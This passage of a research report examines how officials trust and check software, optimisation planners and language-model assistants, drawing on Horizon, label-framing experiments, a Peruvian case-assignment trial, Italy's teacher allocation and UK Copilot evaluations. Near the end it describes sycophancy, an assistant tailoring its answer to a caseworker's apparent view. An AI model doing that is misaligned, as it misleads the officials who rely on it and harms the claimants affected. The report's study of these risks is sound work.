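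The law on computer evidence has been slow to change. In 2022 Marshall responded to a government minister who had said there were no plans to review the presumption that computers work correctly. The UK government then sought views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), but Solicitors Journal still described it as current law later that year. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office first published *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, a page with a dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations.

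The presumption binds courts, not caseworkers, but an official who shares the beliefs Marshall describes could easily trust familiar software too much. If the entitlement calculator in a benefits office shows no error message, she may assume the amount is right. If a claimant disputes it, she may suspect that he entered his income wrongly. She might be more careful with a language model, because she has probably heard that such systems make things up, a common worry among the Scottish public-service staff. She would then examine AI more closely than older software, even where the older software was wrong more often. This hypothesis is reasonable, but neither Robodebt nor Horizon tests it, since neither case includes a comparison with AI.

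### Does the name "AI" change people's judgement?

Researchers can separate the effect of a system's label from that of its technology by describing the same system under different names. Comparing two real programs would mix the two effects. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, ran two such studies online, with 397 and 622 participants. The participants were members of the public recruited through Prolific, not a sample of officials, and more than three-quarters in each study were from the UK.

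In the first study, each participant saw one of ten names, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "decision support system". None of the names referred to an optimisation tool. Participants rated what they associated with the name, without being told what the system did. They considered artificial intelligence less familiar than a computer program and harder for people to control. They also thought it more capable than a decision support system or machine learning, but rated computer programs as relatively capable too.

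The name affected some of these ratings much more than others, accounting for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed but 11% of the variation in how complex it seemed. The name made no significant difference when participants judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather or predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led participants to think of every system simply as "not a human".

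In the second study, participants read a short description of a system or a human manager making a decision about an employee. In one version, the system or manager told the employee which part of a factory's machinery to check. In the other, they evaluated the employee's work at a customer service centre by analysing his calls. Langer and colleagues used six different names for the system. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system or manager to do the job well.

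For the evaluation of Chris's work, participants trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". Their trust in "computer program" and "automated system", the terms that best fit older rule-based software, did not differ significantly from their trust in "artificial intelligence". The study therefore provides no clear evidence that people trust software less when it is called AI instead of an ordinary program.

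Of the six names, "sophisticated statistical model" earned the most trust for evaluating Chris's work and the least for assigning it. Average trust across the names ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 for evaluating his work and from 4.60 to 5.28 for assigning it, so even the least trusted name for assigning work scored higher than the most trusted name for evaluating it. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, American local officials drew similar distinctions between uses of AI.

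The name researchers give a system can still affect whether they find that people prefer a human. For assigning work, participants trusted the human manager significantly more than "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm", an "automated system" or a "sophisticated statistical model", but not significantly more than a "computer program" or a "robot". Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were only about 44 participants for each combination of name and job. But they are a reason for caution about surveys that ask officials what they think of "AI", since the same officials might answer differently about "software".

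These results may not carry over to an office that uses such a tool every day. Unlike a decision-support system, the system in the second study decided without human involvement. Participants also knew almost nothing about the system except its name and its task. Langer and colleagues expect names to matter less when people know how a system works and how accurate it is. A caseworker who has used a fraud score for a year has seen many of its results and would have much less need to judge it by its name.

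Both studies also relied on what people said, so they leave open whether a name changes reliance. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, did measure behaviour. In the second of their two studies, they randomly assigned 568 participants to different names for an AI system and to one of two tasks, predicting stock prices or judging romantic attraction. They used a measure called *weight of advice*, which in its usual form compares how far a person moves towards the advice with how far she could have moved:

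weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If someone first estimates a share price at 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Ignoring the advice scores 0, and adopting it completely scores 1. This measure includes the person's initial estimate, which a count of agreements leaves out.

Participants were more likely to follow advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot" in both tasks. They also preferred the name "algorithm", as did the 115 participants in the first study. Following advice is better evidence of reliance than a trust rating, but the studies did not involve officials or public decisions. They also compared two names used for modern systems, so they can't show whether an official would follow "AI" more or less readily than "the benefits calculator". The result may be more relevant to an office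 choosing a name for its language-model assistant.

Describing a system more accurately may matter more than giving it a better name. The West Point cadets, for example, paid more attention to what they read about their adviser's testing than to whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

A trial registered in 2026 should provide evidence from front-line officials. Choi, Jo and Schnell (2026), in *Value alignment in the public sector*, planned to recruit 1,800 people for an online experiment between 21 May and 22 June. The experiment combines three management styles, such as bureaucratic or participatory, with four ways of presenting the values behind an AI system. It tests, among other things, whether officials are more willing to rely on a system when its stated values match their managers' style. The registration, dated 3 June, lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results.

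The answers will still concern hypothetical cases, and one of the main outcomes, officials' willingness to use AI, is a stated intention. The published design also has no condition with older rule-based software, so the study could show whether the presentation of an AI system affects how officials respond to it, but not whether they would respond differently to coded rules that gave the same advice.

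## How do officials respond to tools that calculate the best allocation?

There is less direct evidence on how officials respond to optimisation tools than on how they respond to AI. In a Peruvian field experiment, an environmental agency finished somewhat fewer cases on time when a program, rather than managers, assigned them to staff. But the managers could not override the program, and the experiment did not measure what they thought of it. In Italy, a faulty program for placing teachers led to court rulings and left some public bodies afraid of automation. No known study compares how the same officials treat AI and optimisation tools.

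### A plan that leaves out the riskiest site

Suppose an agency has 10 inspector-days and four sites it could inspect. Each site has a risk value, an estimate of the harm an inspection would prevent. Site A needs 6 days and has a risk value of 30. Site B needs 5 days and has a value of 24, site C needs 5 days and has a value of 23, and site D needs 4 days and has a value of 15.

Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues (2023), in *From Large Language Models and Optimization to Decision Optimization CoPilot*, describe such problems in terms of decision variables, constraints and an objective. Here the decision variables are whether to inspect each site, the constraint is the 10-day limit, and the objective is the total risk value of the inspected sites. The optimum is the plan with the highest total that can be completed in that time. This is called a knapsack problem because it resembles filling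 a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. The table shows every pair of sites that needs 11 days or fewer.

| Plan | Days needed | Total risk value |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 10 | 47 |
| A and D | 10 | 45 |
| B and D | 9 | 39 |
| C and D | 9 | 38 |
| A and B | 11 | 54 |
| A and C | 11 | 53 |

With 10 days, the best plan is to inspect B and C. This may surprise an official, because A has the highest risk value, both in total and per day (5.0, compared with 4.8 for B). But inspecting A leaves four days, which is only enough for D. If the agency requires an inspection of A, the best total falls by 2 points, or about 4%, to 45. With an eleventh day, the best plan becomes A and B, and the total rises to 54.

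Overriding a plan is also harder than overriding a fraud score. A caseworker can reject one claimant's score without affecting anyone else's, but the sites in a plan draw on the same limited number of inspection days. An official who insists on inspecting A must drop both B and C. A simple log would then record that she rejected both recommended sites, although her only objection was that the plan left out A.

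A compromise can be worse than either plan. If the official prefers A and D but wants to partly follow the tool's advice, she might take one site from each plan. The only such pairs that fit into 10 days are B and D, with a total of 39, and C and D, with 38. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, point out that most algorithms calculate their recommendations on the assumption that people will follow them perfectly. By their reasoning, the tool should recommend A and D if the official is likely to compromise in this way.

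### Disputing the objective

An official can accept the calculation and still reject the plan. Adding up risk values treats several moderate harms as equal to one large harm with the same total. If an accident at A could kill people living nearby, she might prefer to minimise the highest uninspected risk. Inspecting A and D is the best plan for this objective, because the highest risk left uninspected is B's 24, whereas inspecting B and C leaves out A, with a risk value of 30. Both plans use the same data and number of days, and both calculations are correct.

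Choosing between these objectives is a policy judgement that better records of past accidents would not settle. But A's risk value is a prediction, so if the official doubts it, the agency can check whether its estimates were too high or too low by comparing them with what later happened at many similar sites.

In practice the two disputes overlap, because a planner's inputs often include predictions. If A's true risk value were 33, A and D would total 48 and become the best plan even under the original objective. If C needed six days instead of five, B and C would no longer fit. So it makes sense to check whether the plan depends on a doubtful number before arguing about the agency's priorities.

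Wasserkrug and colleagues argue that decision-makers without training in optimisation can't be expected to check the mathematical model for mistakes such as a missing constraint. It's reasonable not to expect them to check the formulas, but an inspector who knows that a site is closed for repairs doesn't need the formulas to reject a plan that includes a visit there.

Officials can also test a tool's plan by proposing another. *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) notes that solutions are easy to compare once they are written down. It can be much harder to know that no better plan exists. If officials can inspect or skip each site, four sites allow 16 possible plans, but 40 sites allow more than a trillion. An official could show that the tool's plan is not the best by proposing a better one. If her plan is no better, she may still be unable to tell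 whether a third would beat both.

### How a Peruvian agency assigned its cases

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment in which Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tested an optimisation program on its own staff in 2023. The agency's legal analysts decide whether firms have broken environmental rules and draft the sanctions. After notifying a firm of the charges, the agency normally has nine months to finish the case or must drop it. Managers had traditionally assigned cases to analysts. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog, hired dozens of temporary analysts, and built the program to take over the assignment.

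The program worked in four steps:

1. It grouped the cases by economic sector and urgency, shuffled them at random, and split them as evenly as possible among the sector's analysts.
2. For each analyst, it solved a knapsack problem, selecting the most valuable set of cases that fitted her available time and a limit on the number of cases.
3. It gave each selected case a timetable, based on the expected duration of each legal stage.
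4. It repeated this for 100 different shuffles and kept the version with the most cases due for completion by the end of the year.

The program optimised which cases an analyst would work on, but a random shuffle decided which analyst received each case. The program had no information about how well an analyst wrote or knew the law of her sector. Choosing the best of 100 shuffles would not have made up for this, because the planned durations depended on a case's sector and complexity, not on the analyst's skill. The experiment is a fair test of this program, but it can't show how managers would compare with a program that used good information about both cases and analysts.

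### Fewer cases finished on time

The final sample had 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Within each of eight sectors, the researchers randomly chose which analysts would receive the program's lists (56 in total) and which would receive cases from their managers (39). The program first produced lists for everyone. The agency then erased the lists for the managers' group and asked managers to share out the same cases among those analysts. This kept the two groups' cases similar, so that a difference in results would reflect who received which case.

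By 31 December 2023, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases in the managers' group and 37.8% of those in the program's group. After adjustment for differences between cases and analysts, the completion rate in the program's group was 5.0 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points lower to almost no difference. A second test compared the result with 1,000 random reassignments of the analysts and gave a p-value of 0.07. The evidence that the program slowed work is therefore only suggestive, but it counts against the large improvement that the agency wanted. The researchers had registered a prediction that the program would increase timely completion.

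Comparisons of fines and appeals showed no clear difference. They cover only cases that had reached the relevant stage, so they can't rule out a change in the quality of the work as a whole.

Both groups also fell far behind the timetable. Every suggested completion date was before the end of December, but analysts with the program's lists finished fewer than four in ten cases by then. Much of the plan was evidently based on cases taking less time than they did.

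Ferreira and Cermeño León think the managers did better because they knew their staff. When managers assigned the cases, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than other analysts to receive a complex one. With the program, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant. The program also did worse than the managers mainly in complex cases.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The extra disadvantage in complex cases was significant only at the lenient 10% level. In a similar analysis in the paper's appendix, it was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between cases and analysts. Experienced analysts were also no more likely than others to finish on time after such an adjustment. Managers may have known things about their analysts that years of experience don't capture, such as who worked reliably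 under pressure. They also had fewer analysts to assign during the experiment, which may have let them choose more carefully than usual.

The researchers separately tested whether showing analysts the suggested completion dates helped. Cases with a visible date were about 4 percentage points more likely to be finished on time, although the interval just includes zero. The gain was 5.3 points for cases that managers had assigned and only 0.5 points for the program's cases, but this difference was not significant. The dates were closer to decision support than the lists were, because analysts were free to ignore them.

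### Did the managers object?

The experiment removed the managers' choice, so it can't show how often they would have rejected the program's advice. It also didn't record whether they thought the program was useful or fair. The agency cancelled nine of the 104 original lists before handing them out, including seven from the managers' group. It also moved around 6% of the remaining original cases to different analysts, about half of them from the managers' group to analysts with the program's lists.

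Some of these changes may have reflected objections, but others may have had practical causes, such as a new analyst who never started work, so they can't be treated as an override rate. When the program ran, the agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts who were supposed to receive its lists.

Ferreira and Cermeño León suggest testing a system in which a program recommends assignments and managers can change them. Their results give some reason to expect that a few of these changes would help. They also cite studies of tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India as evidence that outcomes can get worse when an agency stops officials from using their judgement. An agency that treated every change to an optimised plan as disobedience could lose the benefit of what its managers know.

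### Italy's teacher allocation

The Peruvian program did what its designers intended, but Italy's program for placing teachers had basic faults. Huyskes describes the case in *The Machinery of Government*. The *Buona Scuola* ("good school") reform of 2015 gave permanent posts to about 100,000 teachers on insecure contracts. The program was supposed to place them according to their preferences, scores and CVs. Instead it sent many far from the places they had asked for, often from the south of Italy to the north. It also favoured some teachers with lower scores and less experience over others with higher scores.

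A teacher could accept the program's stated aim but complain that the program had failed to follow it. She would struggle to prove this from her own file, because a post 1,000 kilometres from home might be correct if teachers with higher scores had taken all the nearer ones. To find the mistake, she would need to know that someone with a lower score had received a post she preferred to her own. Many teachers did not understand how the program calculated the scores, and some went to court.

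In 2019 the Regional Administrative Tribunal of Lazio called leaving the decision to an algorithm whose results no human had checked and validated a "serious administrative flaw". A technical report for the court described the program's code as confusing, redundant and written in two programming languages, one of them very old. It also said that the input data had been handled wrongly. According to Huyskes, the rulings established for the first time in Italy that automated decisions of this kind need human review.

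An official who checked each placement separately might have missed the errors, for the same reason that a teacher could not judge her own placement. A better check would search the whole allocation for pairs of teachers in which the lower-scoring one had received a post that the higher-scoring one preferred to her own.

The affair made some officials wary. An interviewee at a state-controlled technology company told Huyskes that it "created fear in administrations" and showed how hard it is to translate administrative practice into mathematics. This is limited evidence of a wider change in attitudes, because only 14 of the 35 people Huyskes approached agreed to an interview. Those 14 may have differed from the people who refused, and not all of them were officials.

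The education ministry nevertheless kept using algorithms to place teachers, and reports of errors continued. In 2022 it released the full documentation, including the code, after two requests from Privacy Network, a digital-rights group where Huyskes worked. Huyskes calls this unprecedented in Italy. Publishing the code lets outsiders check the calculation, but they would also need the input data to find a mistake like the one in the court's technical report.

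### Explaining why a plan is best

The University of Surrey has warned that people trust optimisation systems too readily. Its press release, *We trust AI with life and death decisions*, describes a study by Wolfgang Garn and Mehrdad Amirghasemi in *Annals of Operations Research*. They used the knapsack problem to show how machine-learning models can learn the pattern of an optimiser's decisions. Methods for explaining AI then identify which constraints mattered most and why some options were not chosen. In the inspection example, the explanation might be that A needed too many of the available days.

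According to the press release, the findings imply that growing "blind trust" in these systems creates risks to safety and accountability. But the study demonstrates a method on a mathematical problem and does not measure how much officials or anyone else trust optimisation tools. It provides stronger evidence that such explanations are technically possible than that people need them because they trust the tools too much.

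An explanation from a machine-learning model that imitates the optimiser can also be wrong, because the imitation may fail in the case that worries an official. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) examines a related problem, explanations whose parts don't fit together. It compares its method with two that model each part of the solution separately, using 40 knapsack problems with 25 items each. Separate models could, for example, indicate that the inspection plan includes both A and B, although together they need 11 days.

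For a small problem, an official can get a reliable explanation by running the optimiser again with one change. Requiring an inspection of A lowers the total from 47 to 45. Adding a day shows that A was left out because of a staff shortage. *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) proposes a system built on such what-if questions, with a language model helping to explain the results.

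Specialists have long had ways to examine a plan, but these can be hard for others to use. *Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a *shadow price*, which estimates how much the result would improve if a limit were slightly looser. In the inspection example, the standard calculation values an extra day at 4.8 points because it assumes that inspectors can do part of an inspection. They can't, and the eleventh day adds 7 points. An official who compared 4.8 points with the cost of overtime could wrongly decide against paying for the extra day.

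Aydın and colleagues also argue that people in different roles need different explanations. The official who runs the inspections may want to know whether the plan still works if someone falls ill. A resident near site A wants to know why nobody is coming, and an auditor may ask whether the agency repeatedly neglects poor districts. None of them can get an answer from a shadow price. However, the paper is a call for research. Its examples from delivery firms, hospitals and disaster relief illustrate the argument but don't test it on officials.

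Such a test would be more informative if, as they propose, it measured how often people detect errors in flawed recommendations as well as how much people trust the recommendations. Otherwise an explanation could look successful because it made people accept every plan. For instance, an official who is told, correctly, that B and C score higher than A and D might be less likely to ask whether the score measures the right thing.

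### Comparing AI with optimisation directly

Some research comes close to comparing officials' use of AI and optimisation tools. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) tested how people work with machine-learning models trained to solve knapsack problems with 18 items. The researchers deliberately used these models instead of exact solutions, so the experiment does not show whether people would have treated an optimiser differently. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations* (2021) concerns an allocation that governments had to make, but it compares automated decisions with human ones. Specialist research on budgets, police patrols, school places or refugee placement may contain a closer comparison.

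The Dutch business-rules experiment and the studies of the label "AI" don't answer this question, since none of them tested an optimisation tool. Officials might not distinguish between AI and optimisation. The University of Surrey's headline uses "AI" for optimisation systems, and one Italian agency told Privacy Network that it "did not use algorithms, only computer systems". A survey that simply asked officials whether they trust AI more than optimisation would therefore be hard to interpret.

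An experiment could give serving officials a series of planning problems like the inspection example. Each official would first write down her own plan, then see a recommended one, and then make a final choice. The researchers would tell some officials, chosen at random, that the method had learned from earlier plans, and the others that it had searched for the highest total within the limits. They would also call the tool "AI" for a random half of each group and "planning software" for the other half. Everyone would see the same recommended plans, with the same errors and explanations.

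Both descriptions of the method should be true. The researchers could train a model on solved problems, run an ordinary optimiser alongside it, and use only the problems for which the two produced the same plan. Most of the recommendations should be good, so that officials can get into the habit of accepting them. A few should contain one of two kinds of error. In some, a site would need more days than the tool assumed, which an official could find out from the file. In others, the tool would ignore a written duty, such as inspecting any site after a serious complaint. With a written duty, the researchers would know the right answer, whereas disputes about priorities usually don't have one.

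The main measure would be how often officials accepted a flawed plan that differed from their own. If acceptance depended on the tool's label but not on its described method, the name alone would be affecting their behaviour. If it depended on the method, their beliefs about how each kind of tool works would matter. A separate trust rating could show whether their opinions changed even when their behaviour did not.

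Such an experiment would need about 385 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40%, if each official judged one flawed plan. Having each official judge several flawed plans would reduce that number. An agency could not use even a clear result to decide which tool to buy, because real optimisers and predictive models make different errors. That decision would require a second trial in which each tool made its own errors.

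## How do officials use and check language-model assistants?

Officials can reject a fraud score or propose a different inspection plan, but a language-model assistant often gives them nothing so definite to dispute, because it returns a summary or a draft instead of a recommendation. UK departments have run large trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Most users who answered the surveys liked it and thought it saved them time, and many of those interviewed said they checked its work. But the trials did not measure how many of its mistakes users caught. One department had an analyst mark work done with and without Copilot. In that very small test, Copilot users wrote better summaries but did worse data analysis.

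### A summary without the medical letter

Suppose a woman asks a benefits office to backdate her housing benefit by four weeks, which the law allows if she had good cause for claiming late. Her 40-page file includes a hospital letter confirming that she was a patient for all four weeks. The caseworker asks a language-model assistant to summarise the file. The summary gives the correct dates, rent and income, and includes her report that she was ill, but omits the letter. The caseworker concludes that there is no evidence of the illness and refuses to backdate the claim.

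Suppose an assistant summarises a case file in twelve statements, all true, but leaves out one of the five facts that matter to the decision, and that fact decides the case. A caseworker who checks each statement against the file will find no false ones. To find the omission, she has to start from the file and look for what the summary leaves out, which may take as long as working without the assistant.

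The assistant also never recommended a refusal, so the caseworker had nothing to override, and the office's records would show the decision as her own. Researchers can't calculate Guo and colleagues' reliance level either, because the assistant gave no answer of its own. They could instead give some caseworkers a summary that mentions the letter and others one that omits it, and compare their decisions.

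An official who corrects some errors in a draft and misses others has neither accepted nor rejected it. For example, a caseworker checking an otherwise correct letter to a claimant might fix a wrong date but miss an invented rule a few paragraphs later. A record that she edited the letter would make her look more careful than she was.

Evaluations should compare the assistant's omissions with those of a person doing the same job. A caseworker might also miss a letter on page 31 at the end of a long day. If the assistant missed fewer important facts than hurried staff do, its summaries could improve decisions on average, though its omissions would still harm some claimants.

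### How much time users think they save

The largest UK trial ran from September to December 2024 and gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average time saving of 26 minutes a day, based on a survey that 7,115 users answered. Users chose a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts took the middle of each range. They had no comparison group. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving.

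The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the UK's benefits system, surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 staff who had no licence. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimates a saving of 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks". This is the average of the separate estimates for each task, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 minutes for searching for information. Together, the estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, but only 30% of users said that they saved more than an hour.

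The estimate also depends heavily on one adjustment. It was 11 minutes after the researchers adjusted for grade, age, type of job and similar characteristics, and rose to 19 minutes when they also adjusted for interest in AI. They suggest that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on some tasks without Copilot, but the department collected no data from before the trial that could confirm this. Users may also have differed from non-users in other ways, because staff had volunteered for licences or been nominated by colleagues.

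The Department for Business and Trade asked its Copilot users to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), covers 300 diaries with 1,424 uses of the tool, most often to transcribe or summarise a meeting. For each task, users recorded how long it took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts subtracted the actual time from the estimate to get the time saved, but counted the time spent as a loss if the user discarded the output or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, if a chart took half an hour instead of an estimated two hours, that counted as 1.5 hours saved if the user kept the chart, and half an hour lost if they discarded it.

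This correction reduced the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and for brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours, most of the uncorrected figure. A survey that measures only the time a tool saves may therefore miss much of the extra work it creates.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, apparently estimated a saving of about an hour a week, or about 12 minutes a day, which is less than half the cross-government figure. *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, a short second-hand account from Collab365 Spaces, reports that HMRC allocated 3,000 licences at random and adjusted its estimate for uneven use and for bias in the survey responses. The estimate still relies on what users reported.

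The people who answer such surveys may also use the tool more than their colleagues. In the DWP survey, 65% of users said they used Copilot every day. At the Department for Business and Trade, where software recorded actual use, about 30% of licence holders used it on a given working day, and the average was just over one action per person per day. The departments may differ, but keen users were probably more likely to respond to the survey.

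### When someone else marked the work

The Department for Business and Trade tested the speed and quality of work done with Copilot by watching 11 people do short, fictional office tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst then scored each piece of work from 1 to 5 without knowing which group had produced it. The table gives the average accuracy scores and times.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without (min:sec) |
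|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |

Copilot users summarised faster and more accurately than non-users, who also made mistakes. In data analysis, Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although diary-keepers had reported saving time. Copilot users made slides faster but much less accurately.

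The department concludes that the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, and takes this to suggest that bias had little effect on the reported time savings. The table only partly supports this. The sessions and diaries pointed in the same direction for summaries and emails but in opposite directions for data analysis, and the diaries had shown no saving for slides. Even for emails, the observed saving was 13 seconds, compared with 0.2 hours (12 minutes) in the diaries.

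None of these differences is reliable, because each task had at most three people in either group. Some groups may have been even smaller, because three people's scores can't average 1.5 unless the analyst gave half points. The department also advises caution. The sessions are more useful as a model for a larger test than as a measure of Copilot's quality.

The other trials relied on users' own opinions of quality. At the DWP, 73% of users agreed that Copilot had improved their work. Users also rated their satisfaction with their work about half a point higher than non-users did, on a scale from 1 to 7. But a caseworker who never learned of the hospital letter might be satisfied with her refusal, so high ratings don't establish that the work was correct.

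### How officials say they check

In 19 interviews with its Copilot users, the Department for Work and Pensions found that people were confident in the output when they knew the material and could see whether a summary was right. They were more careful with unfamiliar or complex subjects and with information from the web. Most felt responsible for the final product and said they reviewed and edited what Copilot wrote.

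This is a sensible way to divide one's attention, but summaries are most useful to the readers who are least able to notice what is missing. A person who attended a meeting can easily correct the notes, whereas a caseworker who asks for a summary usually does so because she has not read the file. Some users also relaxed their checks on tasks that usually went well. One said of Copilot's meeting notes, "I barely have to update the notes."

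Checking also uses up some of the time saved. One DWP user had to go back over Copilot's results to see whether they were relevant, and felt it would have been better to do the task by hand from the start. *Evaluation findings* reports that in an earlier Australian government trial, time spent verifying and editing also cancelled out some of the savings.

At the Department for Business and Trade, some users said they did not check every output and might not review one thoroughly if they were not going to share it. This is understandable for a rough note, but a caseworker may also keep her summary of a benefits file to herself and share only the decision she based on it.

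In the diaries, users compared the time they spent on quality checks with the time they would have spent on them without Copilot. In about half of the cases where Copilot wrote an email, users reported spending less time on checks. This could mean that the drafts had fewer mistakes or that people looked less closely. The published figures combine users who did no checks with those who found the comparison meaningless, so they don't show how often people skipped checks.

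The department also asked whether users had ever come across "false or misleading information presented as fact". Twenty-two per cent said yes, 43% said no, and most of the rest did not know or did not answer. These figures don't measure the error rate, because users can report only the errors they notice. The question also asked about false information, so users may not have counted summaries that left something out.

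A manager who reviews the finished work may not know that it needs this kind of check. In the Australian trial, 61% of managers could not confidently identify Copilot's outputs. A manager who doesn't know that a briefing began as a machine summary has no particular reason to ask whether the summary omitted a source.

Little of this evidence comes from people who decide benefit claims. The DWP gave no licences to jobcentre staff or other front-line employees. The cross-government trial did include operational delivery staff, who can include caseworkers and were among the most satisfied users, but their satisfaction doesn't show how well Copilot handled case files. Policy teams were less satisfied, and the Government Digital Service reports that they struggled when sources held conflicting opinions. Many case files contain such conflicts, for example between a claimant's doctor and the department's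 own medical assessor.

### How the request shapes the answer

An assistant's answer also depends on how the official phrases the request. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), a paper for AlgorithmWatch, describes small tests of language models with requests that officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asks for replies to the offices of a centre-left and a centre-right politician, each with an assessment of the evidence on AI regulation. The model assessed the evidence as favouring strong regulation in the first reply and caution in the second, with medium confidence both times.

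Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of recipient, but the two emails also differed in content. The first expressed its office's support for strong regulation, and the second expressed concern about the burden on firms. The analyst had also asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test therefore can't separate the effect of a politician's name from that of the views in the email. The test is still a useful warning, because both emails asked for an evidence-based answer, and an official who requested only one reply would not have seen the contradiction.

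Another test changed only the named source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the source was an economic research institute in Zurich, and at 0.58 when it was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that the foundation would make this argument.

That suspicion was reasonable, since the researchers had swapped the names. But doubt about who made an argument is not a reason to think the argument weaker. As Marsh points out, many people would find an argument more convincing if it came from a former opponent. A caseworker could face a similar problem if an assistant gave less weight to a doctor's letter because the doctor seldom supported such claims. She could check that the summary quoted the letter correctly and still not notice that the assistant had given it less weight.

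These tests don't show how often such shifts occur in government work. Marsh reports that in some cases similar changes had no such effect, or the model detected that it was being asked to support a particular view. The researchers also had to guess what officials type, because governments publish very little about it.

### What public records reveal

Britain, Germany and Switzerland have public registers of government AI projects. These can show that a department has an assistant and what it is for, but not what officials ask it or how its answers affect their decisions. The registers can also go out of date quickly. Redbox, an assistant the UK government built for its own staff, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free.

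*New Scientist* used freedom-of-information law to obtain seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. Among other things, he asked it to define digital inclusion and to explain why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. According to Marsh, the government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

AlgorithmWatch asked for the chatbot prompts of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. His ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister, yet he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. Both statements could be true if the ministry did not count this as official use. Wildberger is a politician, not an official, but the same distinction could hide much of officials' chatbot use. For example, a caseworker who uses a chatbot to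 think through a difficult claim may not record it in the file.

Without such records, it is also hard to notice when many officials receive the same slanted answer. If five policy advisers ask the same assistant similar questions, their briefings may agree, and a minister could mistake them for five independent opinions.

### Checking an assistant by questioning it

Officials can ask an assistant questions, which is an advantage over a fraud score. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States who had worked in, or closely studied, journalism, law, medicine or the public sector. One participant with a legal background complained that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a risk score. Others contrasted AI tools that give a single recommendation with the way doctors discuss difficult cases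 with colleagues, and preferred chatbots because they allow a conversation.

The three participants Yu and colleagues cite for this preference came from journalism and medicine, so it may not be common among officials. Some DWP users, though, valued Copilot as a "critical friend" that suggested improvements to their work. These are opinions about what makes a tool helpful, and neither study tested whether conversation led people to catch more errors.

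In the backdating case, the caseworker could ask the assistant questions and check its answers against the file. She could ask it to list every document with its date and page number. If the file's index shows 14 documents and the list has 13, she knows that something is missing. She could also ask whether anything in the file supports the claimant's account of her illness, and then read the page that the assistant cites.

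Other questions would be less useful. If she asks whether the summary is complete, a yes tells her very little, because it comes from the same system that left out the letter. If she asks the assistant to confirm that the claimant had no good excuse, it may adapt its answer to the view she seems to hold, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. The conversation could then make her more confident in a wrong decision.

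Guidance from the German government and from Cambridge's Bennett School advises officials to try several prompts for the same task, and Marsh supports this. A caseworker who got different answers would know that the wording matters, but matching answers would be less informative because several summaries could all leave out the same letter.

A conventional fraud model also has the advantage of giving the same score whenever it receives the same data, however the caseworker feels about the claimant. With an assistant, the claimant's chances could depend on which questions the caseworker thinks to ask. One caseworker might ask about medical evidence and find a letter that supports the claim, while a colleague with an identical file asks only for a summary and refuses the claim.

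## What helps officials notice a wrong recommendation?

A caseworker can question an AI assistant or look up the facts behind a fraud score, but first she has to suspect a mistake. An agency can try to prompt that suspicion with explanations, confidence figures, training or a second reviewer, or by asking for her own answer before she sees the tool's. None of these works reliably, and few of the experiments tested officials. Averaging her independent assessment with the tool's can cancel errors that nobody notices, provided their errors differ. Some measures mainly increase people's trust in a tool, which may not improve their decisions.

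### What people achieve with AI

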